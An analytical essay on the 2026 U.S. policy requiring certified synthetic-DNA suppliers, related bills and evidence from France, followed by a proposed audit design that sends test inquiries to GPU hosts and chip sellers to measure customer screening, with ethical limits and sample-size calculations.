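On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the laboratory machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the suppliers' duties: screening orders above a minimum length, verifying customers, reporting orders that raise concerns and keeping records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

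The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and their screening software by trying to get past them, which makes the audit study part of enforcement. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified checks but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new DNA-making machines but not the many already in laboratories.

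Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the wider market. Senator Tom Cotton, who also introduced the Chip Security Act, proposed the Senate version in January 2026. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

Gammack supports a binding rule because suppliers that skip screening can win orders from those that screen. Companies that already screen would gain from a rule that imposes the same cost on their competitors, but the suppliers' behaviour in the test fits his argument. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks. She also thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

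France offers some evidence that a legal duty works. Edison and colleagues report that the use of screening tools rose markedly among suppliers serving French researchers after the French rule on some DNA fragments became widely known in 2024. Some of these suppliers had earlier declined free tools. The paper gives no figures for the increase.

### An audit of companies that sell computing power

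A limited search found no comparable audit of GPU hosts, chip resellers or companies that sell access to models, though one may exist. The CISPA researchers bought access from unofficial services and tested which model answered, but they did not test whether the sellers checked their buyers.

Under the cloud audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, each company would report twice a year from its own billing and usage records. These audits could catch a known customer that exceeded a limit, but they would not show whether the company would recognise a customer using a false name. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), compute providers already collect many kinds of customer information, but customers could falsify much of it.

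Researchers could start testing GPU hosts with a plain sales inquiry that asks how much it costs to rent a certain number of GPUs for a month and what the host needs to know first. They would randomly vary whether the customer's ultimate parent is in a permitted country or one listed in the November 2026 rule, and whether the bill goes to the customer or to an unrelated company. This gives four versions of the inquiry, and every reply helps measure the effect of both facts.

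The researchers would record whether the host asked for:

- proof of the contact person's identity
- the company's owners and ultimate parent
- the end user, if that was someone else
- the reason another company was paying

Testers would also record refusals and whether the host passed the inquiry to a compliance officer. They could also ask about the purpose of the rental, but the answer would be weak evidence. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company may struggle to verify customers' statements about planned use.

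The researchers would need to define "compliance" separately for each trade. Because the 2024 proposal is not in force, an American host that asks buyers nothing may not be breaking any rule. Chip exporters, however, must follow up on red flags, so the researchers could compare how they respond to an ordinary inquiry and to one that contains a red flag, such as a distributor that is vague about the final user.

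The ordinary inquiry would also measure how often sellers refuse honest customers. In the shell-company study, agents outside the United States refused 11.1 percent of the control customers but only 8.4 percent of those who looked corrupt. If an audit counted every refusal as a success, a host could score well by turning away anyone with a Chinese name. The versions of the inquiry should therefore differ in facts that matter under the rules, such as the location of a parent company, while the contact person's apparent ethnicity stays the same.

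### Keeping the test lawful

The shell-company researchers obtained an ethics board's approval to deceive people. They argued that the burden was small, nobody came to harm, no other method would work and the benefits were large. Agents spent an estimated three to five minutes on each reply. The researchers destroyed the information that identified individual firms.

The DNA researchers did not sign anything in a false name, since that would have been a crime. An audit of chip sellers should likewise stop before anyone signs an end-user statement, submits a document or pays. Lawyers should review the wording of the inquiries first, because even asking about a prohibited export could cause legal trouble, and the team should tell BIS in advance, as the DNA researchers told the FBI. An audit that stops this early can't test whether a seller would spot a forged ownership chart. A company could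 authorise a deeper test of its own staff or resellers, but the companies that volunteer might be unusually careful.

Destroying the names protects sellers from punishment based on a single email, but it also prevents BIS from following up with the worst sellers. Government tests like NIST's would allow that follow-up, provided that sellers could challenge the findings.

### How many sellers would it take?

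Suppose that 50 percent of sellers ask for ownership details when they receive one version of the inquiry, and 70 percent when they receive another. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of replies needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

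Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. If the shares are 0.5 and 0.7, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 and the squared difference is 0.04. This gives an n of about 91.

Many sellers won't reply. In the shell-company study, about half of the agents in the international sample replied, but only 22.7 percent of those in the American sample did.

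| Shares to tell apart | Replies per group | Inquiries per group if half reply | Inquiries per group if 22.7% reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 | 1,697 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 182 | 401 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 72 | 159 |

These figures assume that both versions of the inquiry draw replies from the same kinds of sellers. If careful sellers ignore the suspicious version, its replies will come from careless ones and make checking look worse than it is. A safer analysis counts every inquiry, answered or not. If half of the sellers reply, shares of 50 and 70 percent among the replies become 25 and 35 percent of all inquiries, and telling those apart takes about 326 inquiries per group.

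There may not be many suitable hosts to test. Narahari's price comparison included 53 providers of H100s, and other sellers may be hard to find or have nothing to rent. SemiAnalysis got no answer when it asked for gaming cards on Akash, and a careless auditor could have mistaken the lack of a reply for screening.

Because there are so few hosts, the researchers could send each one both versions a few months apart, in random order, and compare its two responses. The shell-company researchers also approached agents more than once, at least three months apart. Comparing each host with itself usually requires fewer hosts, but a second unusual inquiry makes it more likely that someone will recognise the test.

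Researchers can answer a simpler question with a smaller sample. If 70 percent of all sellers ask for ownership details, researchers would need about 47 replies from a random sample to show that more than half do. If all 53 hosts on Narahari's list answered, researchers could count how many asked rather than estimate the share.
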